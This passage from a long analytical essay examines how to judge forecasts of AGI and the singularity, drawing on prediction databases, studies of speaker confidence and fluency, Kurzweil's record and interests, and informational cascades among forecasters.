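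When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the groups did differ. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the overall pattern fits the surveys in which AGI specialists expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do.

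Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict a technological breakthrough will happen just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds to computers gave dates close to their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly called this pattern a law in 2007 and named it after her and the writer Joel Garreau.

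Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12, or 22 percent, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after it, about 18 percent would have fallen that close, so there is little sign of the law. But the test covers only a strict version of the law. A 40-year-old forecaster who expects AI at 65 could still be hoping to live to see it, yet that prediction would count as evidence against the law.

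The database can't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. It also contains only published predictions, and people who expect nothing to happen for a century have less reason to publish. It appears to count all the answers to Michie's 1972 survey as a single prediction, which would give one enthusiast's book as much weight as a whole group of cautious researchers.

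### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly predicted advances a little too early, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

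| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
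| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054. Todd: a 7% chance by the end of 2027 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, which mathematicians have yet to confirm |

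(The Forecasting Research Institute gave the record time horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April. Todd may be counting from the release of a model that METR measured later.)

In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks that about three of the article's informal projections were on track and three or four were too slow. He later made formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, of which three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

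The timing of Todd's comparison favours his conclusion, because by October a year-end forecast can already be proved too low but usually not too high. Todd says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too optimistic, and nobody will know until the year is over.

The misses are also correlated. If AI as a whole moved onto a faster trend, scores in mathematics and programming would beat expectations together, and so might revenue. The six misses would then be closer to a single surprise than to six separate ones. Computers can also often check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easier to train AI on those subjects. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, including Todd, have been right.

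The FrontierMath scores may not be strictly comparable either, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026. But those corrections could hardly explain why AI came close in 2026 to Todd's figure for 2030. His main finding is convincing for tests of ability, but much less convincing for AI's effects on the world.

### Scoring a sceptic

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

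Marcus gave no probability, so a scorer has to supply one. Reading "pure fantasy" as 5 percent seems generous. At 5 percent, the squared error is 0.90 if the event happened, compared with 0.25 for someone who had no idea and said 50 percent. Whether it happened depends on which problems count. If AI had to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the forecast can't be scored until mathematicians have checked OpenAI's proof, which could take years. If any important open problem counts, Marcus was wrong, because AI had already helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026.

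Judging Marcus by a single remark is no fairer than judging Kurzweil by seven failed predictions. A proper score would include all of Marcus's forecasts, including his forecast that no singularity will come this decade, which nobody can mark correct until the decade ends.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his scepticism much easier to score by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, with dates as late as 2050. A year later, he began grading them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), and he planned to do so every year. He can't quietly drop the failures, because readers already have the list. But he grades himself, as Kurzweil did, so independent judges should repeat the grading.

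Sceptics also have an advantage that scorers need to allow for. Most dramatic things don't happen in any particular year, so someone who doubts all of them will usually be right. A forecast that something won't happen before 2040 also looks correct every year until then, but it should be scored only once. Sceptics do risk being too certain. Luu quotes Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, as saying there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share. If he meant a probability of zero, his squared error is 1, the worst possible.

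### When a famous success is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens but are wrong more often the rest of the time. The few people who predict a great change still become famous, and sceptics who miss it look foolish.

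Suppose 100 new technologies appear and five of them change the world. An excitable forecaster predicts that 40 will, including four of the five that do. A careful forecaster picks only four and is right about two.

| | Excitable forecaster | Careful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| World-changing technologies predicted | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 36 | 2 |
| World-changing technologies missed | 1 | 3 |
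| Total mistakes | 37 | 5 |

Someone who remembers only the five great successes will think the excitable forecaster is twice as good as the careful one. But the excitable forecaster's next prediction of a revolution has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2 for the careful forecaster.

A writer at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objected that the *Wall Street Journal* data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The result might be weaker in another period, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those years, and the experiments provide separate evidence for it.

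Denrell and Fang's result is about probabilities, so it doesn't apply to everyone who has made a bold and correct prediction. Some of those people knew something that others didn't. An excitable forecaster may also be more useful to an investor who can make a thousand times the stake on a success and lose only the stake on a failure. But a reader deciding whether to believe a forecaster's next prediction also needs to see the false alarms.

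### From benchmarks to a singularity date

A forecaster who correctly predicts AI's test scores for 2026 has earned some trust about scores for 2027. How much the correct prediction supports their date for the singularity depends on what people who don't expect one predicted for the same tests.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a singularity by 2035, and AI then reaches some test score early. If the early score was 80 percent likely in a world heading for a singularity and 60 percent likely in any other, Bayes' rule raises the reader's estimate to only about 13 percent. If the early score was only 10 percent likely in any other world, the estimate rises to about 47 percent.

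The recent results are strong evidence against anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025. They are weaker evidence against someone who expected rapid progress on tests but thinks chip shortages or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas will prevent an intelligence explosion, because accelerating and slowing progress can look similar at first.

Forecasts also tend to be less accurate the further ahead they are made. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions about politics and economics were little better than chance five years ahead. Luu suggests that it may be easier to predict whether a technological trend will continue, and some of the people he studied did well over longer periods. But Kurzweil's score fell from 42 percent at ten years to 24 percent at twenty, and his date for the singularity was forty years away when he published it.

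Forecasters who want early results to support their forecast of a distant date should make short-term predictions that their opponents reject. For example, someone who expects an intelligence explosion in the 2030s could predict that by 2028, research teams using AI will make discoveries five times as fast as similar teams without it. If most sceptics expect the teams using AI to be less than twice as fast, the result will favour one side.

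## Weighing a famous or persuasive speaker

Most people who hear a singularity forecast don't have a scored record of the speaker's earlier predictions. They have only the presentation and perhaps a well-known name to go on. Psychologists have studied how presentation and reputation affect audiences, but the best-known experiments used lectures, stock tips and guesses about people's weight rather than forecasts about AI or the singularity, and most participants were students. The experiments show how delivery and confidence can affect an audience, but not how much either contributes to anyone's belief in a singularity.

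### What delivery does to an audience

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a professional actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the training of doctors. They introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, gave him impressive false credentials, and coached him to be warm and witty while contradicting himself and saying nothing of substance. Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, summarises their hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture can make even experienced students feel satisfied that they have learned from meaningless content. Most of the 55 listeners gave the lecture good ratings, and none detected the hoax.

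The experiment had no comparison group that heard a dull version of the lecture, or a version with real content, so the good ratings might have come from the delivery, the credentials, politeness, or the listeners' unfamiliarity with game theory. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, tested such explanations by showing the original video to several new groups of students. Every group rated the lecture well, but when Peer and Babad asked directly about learning, they found that the students had enjoyed the lecture without believing it had taught them anything. The evidence for the good ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that a charming speaker can make an audience believe nonsense, which people often cite Dr Fox to prove.

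A 1975 follow-up by Ware and Reed Williams is more useful because they varied delivery and content separately. According to the abstract, which Discover magazine reprinted, 207 students watched a lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test. They scored higher after expressive lectures, and also after lectures with more content. Their ratings rose with the amount of content when the delivery was flat, but when the lecturer was expressive, they rated thin lectures about as highly as full ones. Feeling impressed after a lively talk is therefore a poor guide to how much was in it.

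People may also misjudge how much they have learned. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed participants a roughly one-minute video of an instructor explaining a point of cat genetics. In one version she spoke fluently and looked at the camera, and in the other she read the same words haltingly from her notes. Participants who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

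Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, repeated the one-minute test with a 22-minute lecture, which is closer to the length of a keynote speech. Students again preferred the fluent instructor, and their test scores again did not differ consistently, but they did not reliably think they had learned more from her. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, did find again that fluency made students overestimate their learning. Fluent speakers fairly reliably get better ratings, but they only sometimes make people overestimate what they have learned.

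### Confident advisers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone studied the effect of confidence separately from voice and charm. They asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University (2001) said in a press release about the research that the advisers judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one.

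The students thought the more confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how often the students thought that adviser had been on the right side of 50 percent. A Brier score helps avoid this mistake because it penalises misplaced certainty.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how people judge an adviser's credibility when they can find out whether the adviser is right. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95 percent sure or about 30 percent sure. The adviser was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row, and participants learned the true weight after each guess. The confident adviser who was always wrong got the lowest average credibility rating, 2.2 out of 5. The less confident adviser who was always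 wrong got 2.8.

In a second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, gave others none, and offered it to the rest in exchange for a lottery ticket. They measured how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's figure.

| Feedback on accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unsure adviser |
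|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser almost completely, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to check a confident adviser. When feedback was for sale, 35 percent of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one.

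Nobody can get feedback on a forecast for 2045 until 2045. The speaker's older predictions offer some feedback, but grading them takes a lot of work. Stuart Armstrong needed 34 volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for a single year. If people treat futurists as the participants treated their advisers, they will be most easily swayed when a forecast is distant, and will rarely look up a confident speaker's record. That is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which people guessed weights for a chance at a $100 prize. The participants also had a good reason to defer, because the researchers had told them that the advisers had seen better photographs.

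*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively tend to see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying how sure they were, even if their average confidence fell. Readers can sensibly look for that variation, because a forecaster who is as sure about medicine in 2040 as about next year's chips has probably not thought about each separately.

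### Fame and accuracy

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compared the forecasts of 284 experts on politics and economics with what later happened. The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. His explanation was that experts who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs, give simpler and more confident interviews but forecast worse than experts who draw on many ideas.

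Tetlock's finding about fame comes from comparing experts only with one another, so it is no reason to trust someone merely for being unknown. It also may not apply to technology, because his experts forecast things like elections and wars, and a famous person in technology may have built the thing under discussion.

Luu offers a closer comparison, because he graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He says he reached conclusions similar to Tetlock's before reading other people's evaluations. The futurists who did badly tended to apply a few big ideas to subjects they knew little about. Luu scored one of them at 3 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku, who has had a nationally syndicated American radio show since 2006 and often appears on talk shows. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry, at 50 percent.

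This contrast is partly a result of the method. Luu chose the better forecasters because he remembered them as having a decent record, and he acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Marking speakers down just for being famous would go too far, but fame adds nothing to the evidence when a speaker is famous for one idea and that idea produced the forecast.

### How Kurzweil became an authority

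Kurzweil first became known as an inventor. He created the first program that could read printed text in any font, turned it into a reading machine for blind people, and then built an electronic keyboard that sounded like a real piano, after his customer Stevie Wonder complained about existing ones. By 2007, he was also a professional speaker, according to *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007). He had given 40 speeches the previous year at $25,000 each, for a total of $1 million. He had written five books, and two films were in production: a documentary about him and an adaptation of *The Singularity Is Near*, which he was writing and co-producing.

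Bill Gates twice invited Ray Kurzweil to dinner to ask about the future of technology, and called him a "visionary thinker and futurist". Gates was well placed to judge an inventor of software, but in that compliment he didn't mention Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. An endorsement supports a forecast only if the endorser examined and accepted it. Kurzweil also influenced people who drew gloomier conclusions. O'Keefe notes that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote his apocalyptic cover story for *Wired* in 2000 after talking with Kurzweil.

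His standing grew over the next few years. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University (Fortune, 2017). When the website Big Think posted a video of Kurzweil, it credited a recent *Time* cover story with bringing his theories into the mainstream. Google co-founder Larry Page hired him after his 2012 book to "bring natural language understanding to Google", as Kurzweil put it (quoted in the Morning Star). A 2025 book review from the Cato Institute gives his title there as principal researcher and "AI visionary". Google's decision to hire him is good evidence that people who knew the field valued his work on language, but not that they agreed with his dates.

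The press often repeats a second credential, the 86 percent accuracy rate that Kurzweil gave his own predictions. Peter Diamandis put the figure in the title of his Metatrends article, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. In it, he calls Kurzweil his mentor and co-founder and writes that since ChatGPT, the prediction of human-level AI by 2029 "sounds inevitable". Readers who see the figure in several articles may think that several people have checked it, but the articles all rely on Kurzweil's own grading. Independent judges gave him far lower scores.

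Old forecasts also keep returning as news. In November 2026 a Croatian newspaper, *Glas Slavonije*, reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* article under the headline *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"; Orf, 2026). Nineteen years from 2026 is 2045, the date Kurzweil gave in his 2005 book. Orf also writes that in 1999 Kurzweil expected AGI once a machine could do a trillion operations per second, which he put in 2029. Supercomputers had already reached that speed by 1999, and Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was then about 20,000 times higher, so a reader who relied on this article to check the forecast would use the wrong threshold.

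### "Welcome to the Singularity"

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) is the lead article in a package of the same name that Fortune published on 21 November 2026. It begins with a letter that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, sent to investors in August. They wrote that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Kahn then cites Musk, Altman and Hassabis, along with Jack Clark of Anthropic, who told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year.

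Four of the six people lead AI companies, and the other two run a company that benefits when more people start online businesses, so their statements are less independent than they can seem when read together. The article is also more tentative than its title. The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and Kahn writes that whether the singularity has arrived may be a matter of interpretation.

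The article includes real data from Stripe. The number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service had more than doubled since January, and new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50 percent in a year. The median new business was earning 50 percent more than the previous year's had at the same stage. These figures come from one company and may partly reflect its success in winning customers, but an analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute also found growth, with 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed fairly flat.

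If AI caused all of this, it has made starting a small business much easier. That is an important economic change, but it doesn't show that AI is improving itself or that nobody can predict what comes next. The 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October are better evidence for Clark's version of the singularity, in which science advances faster than people can follow. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the papers. But mathematics is only one subject, and unread proofs may contain mistakes.

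Kahn goes too far when he writes that the "extraordinary acceleration of change" is not up for debate. AI is improving fast, but on Epoch AI's index its rate of improvement has been fairly steady since 2024 rather than accelerating.

A companion article, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), quotes six people on whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it, and whether it will become conscious, but not on whether a singularity is happening. Five of the six work for or advise technology companies with a stake in the subject. These ties don't fully determine their opinions. Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind expects researchers to take AI consciousness seriously fairly soon, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI insists that AIs are not conscious.

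Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The day after the proof package appeared, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, according to Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026). Nobody had yet verified the proof. Ziua News notes that even a correct proof would not show that AI is superintelligent in general or that it can improve itself without limit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that we supposedly have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself in all conditions.

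### What speakers stand to gain

A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn, so anyone selling shares in an AI company benefits greatly if investors believe superintelligence is close. That belief also helps the company recruit staff and get the attention of governments. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $1.45 trillion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. Marcus argues that outlandish claims are now "practically in the job description" of a chief executive.

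A speaker's financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false and may not explain why the speaker believes it. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a friend in 2007 that the singularity would arrive by 2040. He co-founded Anthropic fourteen years later, so he evidently didn't invent the idea to attract investors. But he was interested in Kurzweil's ideas at the time and urged friends to join him at conferences on the singularity. His agreement with Kurzweil is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from someone who reached the same view independently.

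In 2026 some company leaders also called for a slowdown, including Amodei in September. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself and said the whole industry would probably have to change course.

Lawyers give extra weight to a statement against interest, because people seldom say something that will lose them money or damage their reputation unless they believe it. This reasoning works only if the speaker expects to lose more than they gain by making the statement. A company that stops its own training while its rivals continue makes a real sacrifice. Its leader sacrifices much less by asking for everyone to slow down together, and if the company is ahead, it may keep its lead.

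A warning can serve other interests too. It signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Rules that a large company can afford may keep out smaller ones. Amodei has also argued, on national security grounds, for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He may be right, but the policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Wang posted shortly after an employee of a rival company announced the Riemann result, and a change of course by the whole industry would restrain that rival too. None of this shows that either man is insincere.

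Even a sincere warning that harmed the speaker's interests would show only that the speaker believes it. These warnings are hardly against the speaker's interest when it comes to timing, because a warning that superintelligence is about to arrive contains the same forecast as a boast. A chief executive who told investors that the latest model was disappointing, or that AGI now looked ten years further away, would be speaking against interest, and that statement would deserve more weight than another forecast of an early date.

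Kurzweil has interests of his own. In 2007, besides his speaking fees, he had a company that sold food supplements for a longer life, and he was raising money for a hedge fund. In 2026, Fortune quoted him arguing for expanding the mind with machines and identified him alongside the quotation as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on connecting brains to computers. His strongest interest may be personal. His father died at 58, and O'Keefe describes him taking more than 200 pills a day in the hope of living until technology can keep him alive indefinitely. He will be 97 in 2045, so he would probably not live to see a singularity that came much later.

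Kurzweil said he would find patterns in markets as he had in speech, so the hedge fund's returns could have provided a useful test. But he declined to reveal them, citing financial regulations. The investor Vinod Khosla said only that he was "a very happy investor".

Sceptics also have audiences and reputations to protect. Marcus writes a newsletter for readers who expect him to find fault with AI companies, and a sudden breakthrough would embarrass him. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is pursuing a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. Mitch Kapor has staked $10,000 on his bet against Kurzweil. He told O'Keefe that the singularity was "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people" and driven by a religious impulse, but the believers' motives have no bearing on whether their forecast is right. One advantage of bets like his and Marcus's over commentary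 is that the sceptic can lose them.

Politicians also choose the forecasts that suit them. Common Dreams quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who cited warnings from engineers at AI companies when she called for a pause in development and a ban on superintelligence. If she accepts these companies' warnings as authoritative, she should have a reason for rejecting their reassurances.

### Taking a talk apart

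A listener can separate a talk's evidence from its performance with six steps.

1. Read the words in a transcript or a detailed report. If you have already watched the talk, wait a day.
2. Write down each claim on its own line, including any that the slides only suggest.
3. Mark each one as data (somebody measured it), inference (it follows if certain premises are true), analogy (it relies on a likeness to another case) or hope (the speaker offers no support).
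4. Look up the data at its source.
5. Delete the speaker's name, job and admirers, and ask whether you would accept each claim from a stranger.
6. Find the claims on which the date depends, and see whether they are still standing.

The fourth step matters because a speaker can get a number wrong in a way that supports the forecast. Kurzweil based his failed 2001 forecast about life expectancy on the claim that it was already growing by "almost a half a year every year". Luu found that it was growing by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence about the maximum human lifespan.

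In April 2007 Kurzweil spoke to about 400 people at the World Innovation Forum in Newport Beach, California, with a documentary crew following him. O'Keefe, who attended, reported his main claims. He writes that Kurzweil tends to speak in a monotone in conversation but "comes alive onstage" with well-tried jokes, which is a good reason to judge the claims by the words alone.

| Claim in the talk | Kind | What remains without the speaker's name |
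|---|---|---|
| Information technologies are doubling in power every year | Data | Decades of rapid improvement, though graphics chips took about two and a half years to double per dollar between 2006 and 2021 |
| Doubling every year multiplies power by 1,000 in ten years | Inference | All of it: ten doublings make 1,024 |
| The Human Genome Project was 1 percent complete after seven of its fifteen years, yet finished on schedule | Data | Broadly right: it finished in 2003, after thirteen years |
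| Technology as a whole is near its own 1 percent moment | Analogy | Nothing, unless someone can say what 100 percent is |
| Scientists miss the trend because they think in straight lines | Inference | A possible reason why people disagree, but no evidence about who is right |
| Everything is becoming information technology | Inference | Some of it: computers can read DNA, but patients still have to try the drugs |
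| Medicine will therefore advance as fast as computing | Hope | Little, since he gives no measured rate for medicine |
| Computers will surpass people in intelligence by 2027 | Inference | A premise about cheaper hardware, with no account of the software |
| The singularity will come by about 2045 | Inference | Nothing beyond the claims above |

The genome story is probably the most persuasive part of the talk, because the critics in it were wrong. But the project's scientists knew roughly how many letters they had to read, so they could tell that they had read 1 percent and that seven more doublings would finish the job. Nobody knows how much progress separates present computers from human intelligence. Another speaker could have argued for the opposite forecast by citing passenger aircraft, whose speed rose for decades and then stopped rising around 1970.

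Without Kurzweil's name, the talk still makes a good case that computing would keep getting much cheaper and that the results would surprise people who expected linear progress. That case was worth hearing in 2007, but it doesn't support either date, because both depend on how much computing power intelligence requires and where the software will come from. The talk's date of 2027 also differs from the 2029 in his own book, published two years earlier. Either Kurzweil or O'Keefe may have made the change.

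A talk has to leave things out, so it would be unfair to judge Kurzweil's forecast on the talk alone. His dates also depend on his book's estimate of the brain's computing power and its argument about software, so readers need to assess those too. At this stage, readers can also consider his record, one claim at a time. He developed systems that read print and recognise speech, so his opinion on whether computers will learn to understand language deserves attention. He has no comparable experience of curing diseases, and nobody has experience of a singularity.

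## Correcting for group influence

Agreement among forecasts of when a singularity will happen can be weaker evidence than it looks. If most of the forecasters read the same few authors or borrowed each other's dates, a hundred forecasts may contain little more information than two or three. Forecasters are herding when they move towards each other's published views instead of reporting independent judgements, which can happen even when they are all honest and sensible.

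### How two opinions become a consensus

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how a group can converge on the same choice without pooling what its members know. In an informational cascade, each person does best to copy the people who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether AGI will come "soon" or "late", and the two are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has a private signal, such as an unpublished result, that is right 70 percent of the time. Everyone hears the announcements but sees only their own signal. When the evidence is evenly balanced, researchers follow their own signal.

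The first two researchers both have "soon" signals and say "soon". The third has a "late" signal. Each "soon" signal multiplies the odds of "soon" by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "late" signal divides them by the same amount:

odds of "soon" = (7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

That is a probability of 70 percent, so the third researcher rationally says "soon" despite having evidence for "late". The fourth knows the third would have said "soon" with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from the announcement and faces the same choice, as does every later researcher.

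The first two signals are both wrong 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and then the whole group is wrong. They are both right 49 percent of the time. In the remaining 42 percent, they cancel out and the next two researchers start again. A cascade is therefore wrong about 16 percent of the time (9 / (9 + 49)). If 101 researchers revealed their signals instead, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time.

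An outsider who hears 20 researchers in a row say "soon" can greatly overestimate the evidence for it. If the announcements were independent, the odds in favour of "soon" would be about 23 million to one. In the cascade they are only 5.4 to one, because only the first two announcements contain any information. This also makes the cascade fragile. If somebody published a single "late" result, the next researcher with a "late" signal would have balanced evidence and could say "late", however many people had already said "soon".

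Real forecasters often give reasons and probabilities, which makes a cascade less likely. If the third researcher had to state a probability, it would be 70 percent after a "late" signal and 93 percent after a "soon" signal, so listeners could tell which signal the researcher had received. A journalist who reports only that another expert expects AGI soon leaves that information out.

### Seeing other people's estimates

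In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and let them revise each answer several times. Some students saw the other answers in their group or the average, while others saw neither. Those who saw this information gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

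Suppose three people predict when AGI will arrive, then revise their dates after seeing each other's. Suppose also that the true date turns out to be 2060.

| | Before seeing the others | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2030, 2040, 2080 | 2045, 2050, 2055 |
| Average forecast | 2050 | 2050 |
| Error of the average | 10 years | 10 years |
| Average error of each person | 23 years | 10 years |
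| Does the range include 2060? | Yes | No |

The individual forecasters have become more accurate by moving towards the average, but the group as a whole has learned nothing. Anyone who sees only the later forecasts will think the date of the singularity is much more certain than it is.

This also helps to explain some results that seem to contradict Lorenz's. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 after they saw each other's answers. Individuals' estimates became more accurate, but this doesn't show that the group's average did.

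Discussion sometimes improves a group's average estimate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends on both how far a few people dominate the discussion and how the first estimates are spread out, so there is no general rule about whether discussion makes a crowd more or less accurate.

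The experiments also used questions with known answers, and Lorenz's students exchanged estimates without giving reasons. Forecasters with settled views about AI seem harder to move, since months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament changed few minds. Herding may have more effect on people still forming a view.

### Where singularity forecasts spread

From 1991, much of the early discussion of the singularity took place on the Extropians mailing list, which grew out of a magazine founded by the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow. The extropians wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom readers now encounter as separate authorities, were arguing with each other there in the 1990s.

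In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wrote "Singularitarian Principles" for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. He soon began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and the institute turned to making AI safe.

The institute ran the Singularity Summits, public conferences held from 2006 to 2012. They brought Kurzweil and other believers together with scientists, investors and some critics, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California, promoted the idea of accelerating change through courses for executives and entrepreneurs. It later took over the Summit.

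LessWrong, a discussion website that Yudkowsky started in 2009, publishes long essays on reasoning and AI. Readers vote on the essays and criticise them in the comments. More than the other three, the site has given people a place to attack each other's forecasts in detail.

A group can consist mostly of believers without having persuaded anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers expect a singularity soon. If half of them join a group devoted to the subject, along with 2 percent of the other researchers, the group has 50 believers and 18 doubters. About 74 percent of the group then expects a singularity soon, compared with 10 percent of the field. Doubters are also more likely to leave, because few people want to keep discussing something they don't expect to happen.

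For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about computers with subjective experience. They recruited partly through research groups on the subject and AI safety organisations, and warned that they had probably over-represented people who think the subject is important. Yet the median participant gave a 50 percent chance of such a computer by 2050, and a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers produced the same year. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because Caviola and Saad counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which is a harder condition to meet. Still, selecting interested people doesn't always change the date very much.

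Interested people may also know more about AI. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that forecasting sites such as Metaculus attract many people who work in AI or worry about it, which could help explain why the sites' AI forecasts were better than the superforecasters'.

### Money, certainty and religion

The sociologist Harro van Lente studied how promises about technology turn into obligations. Researchers promise a result to attract support. Once funders and companies put that result on their agendas, researchers must deliver it. Other groups then join in because they can't risk being left out. In 2006 Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues reviewed this field, the sociology of expectations. They argued that expectations direct money, attract allies and coordinate work, as well as describing the future.

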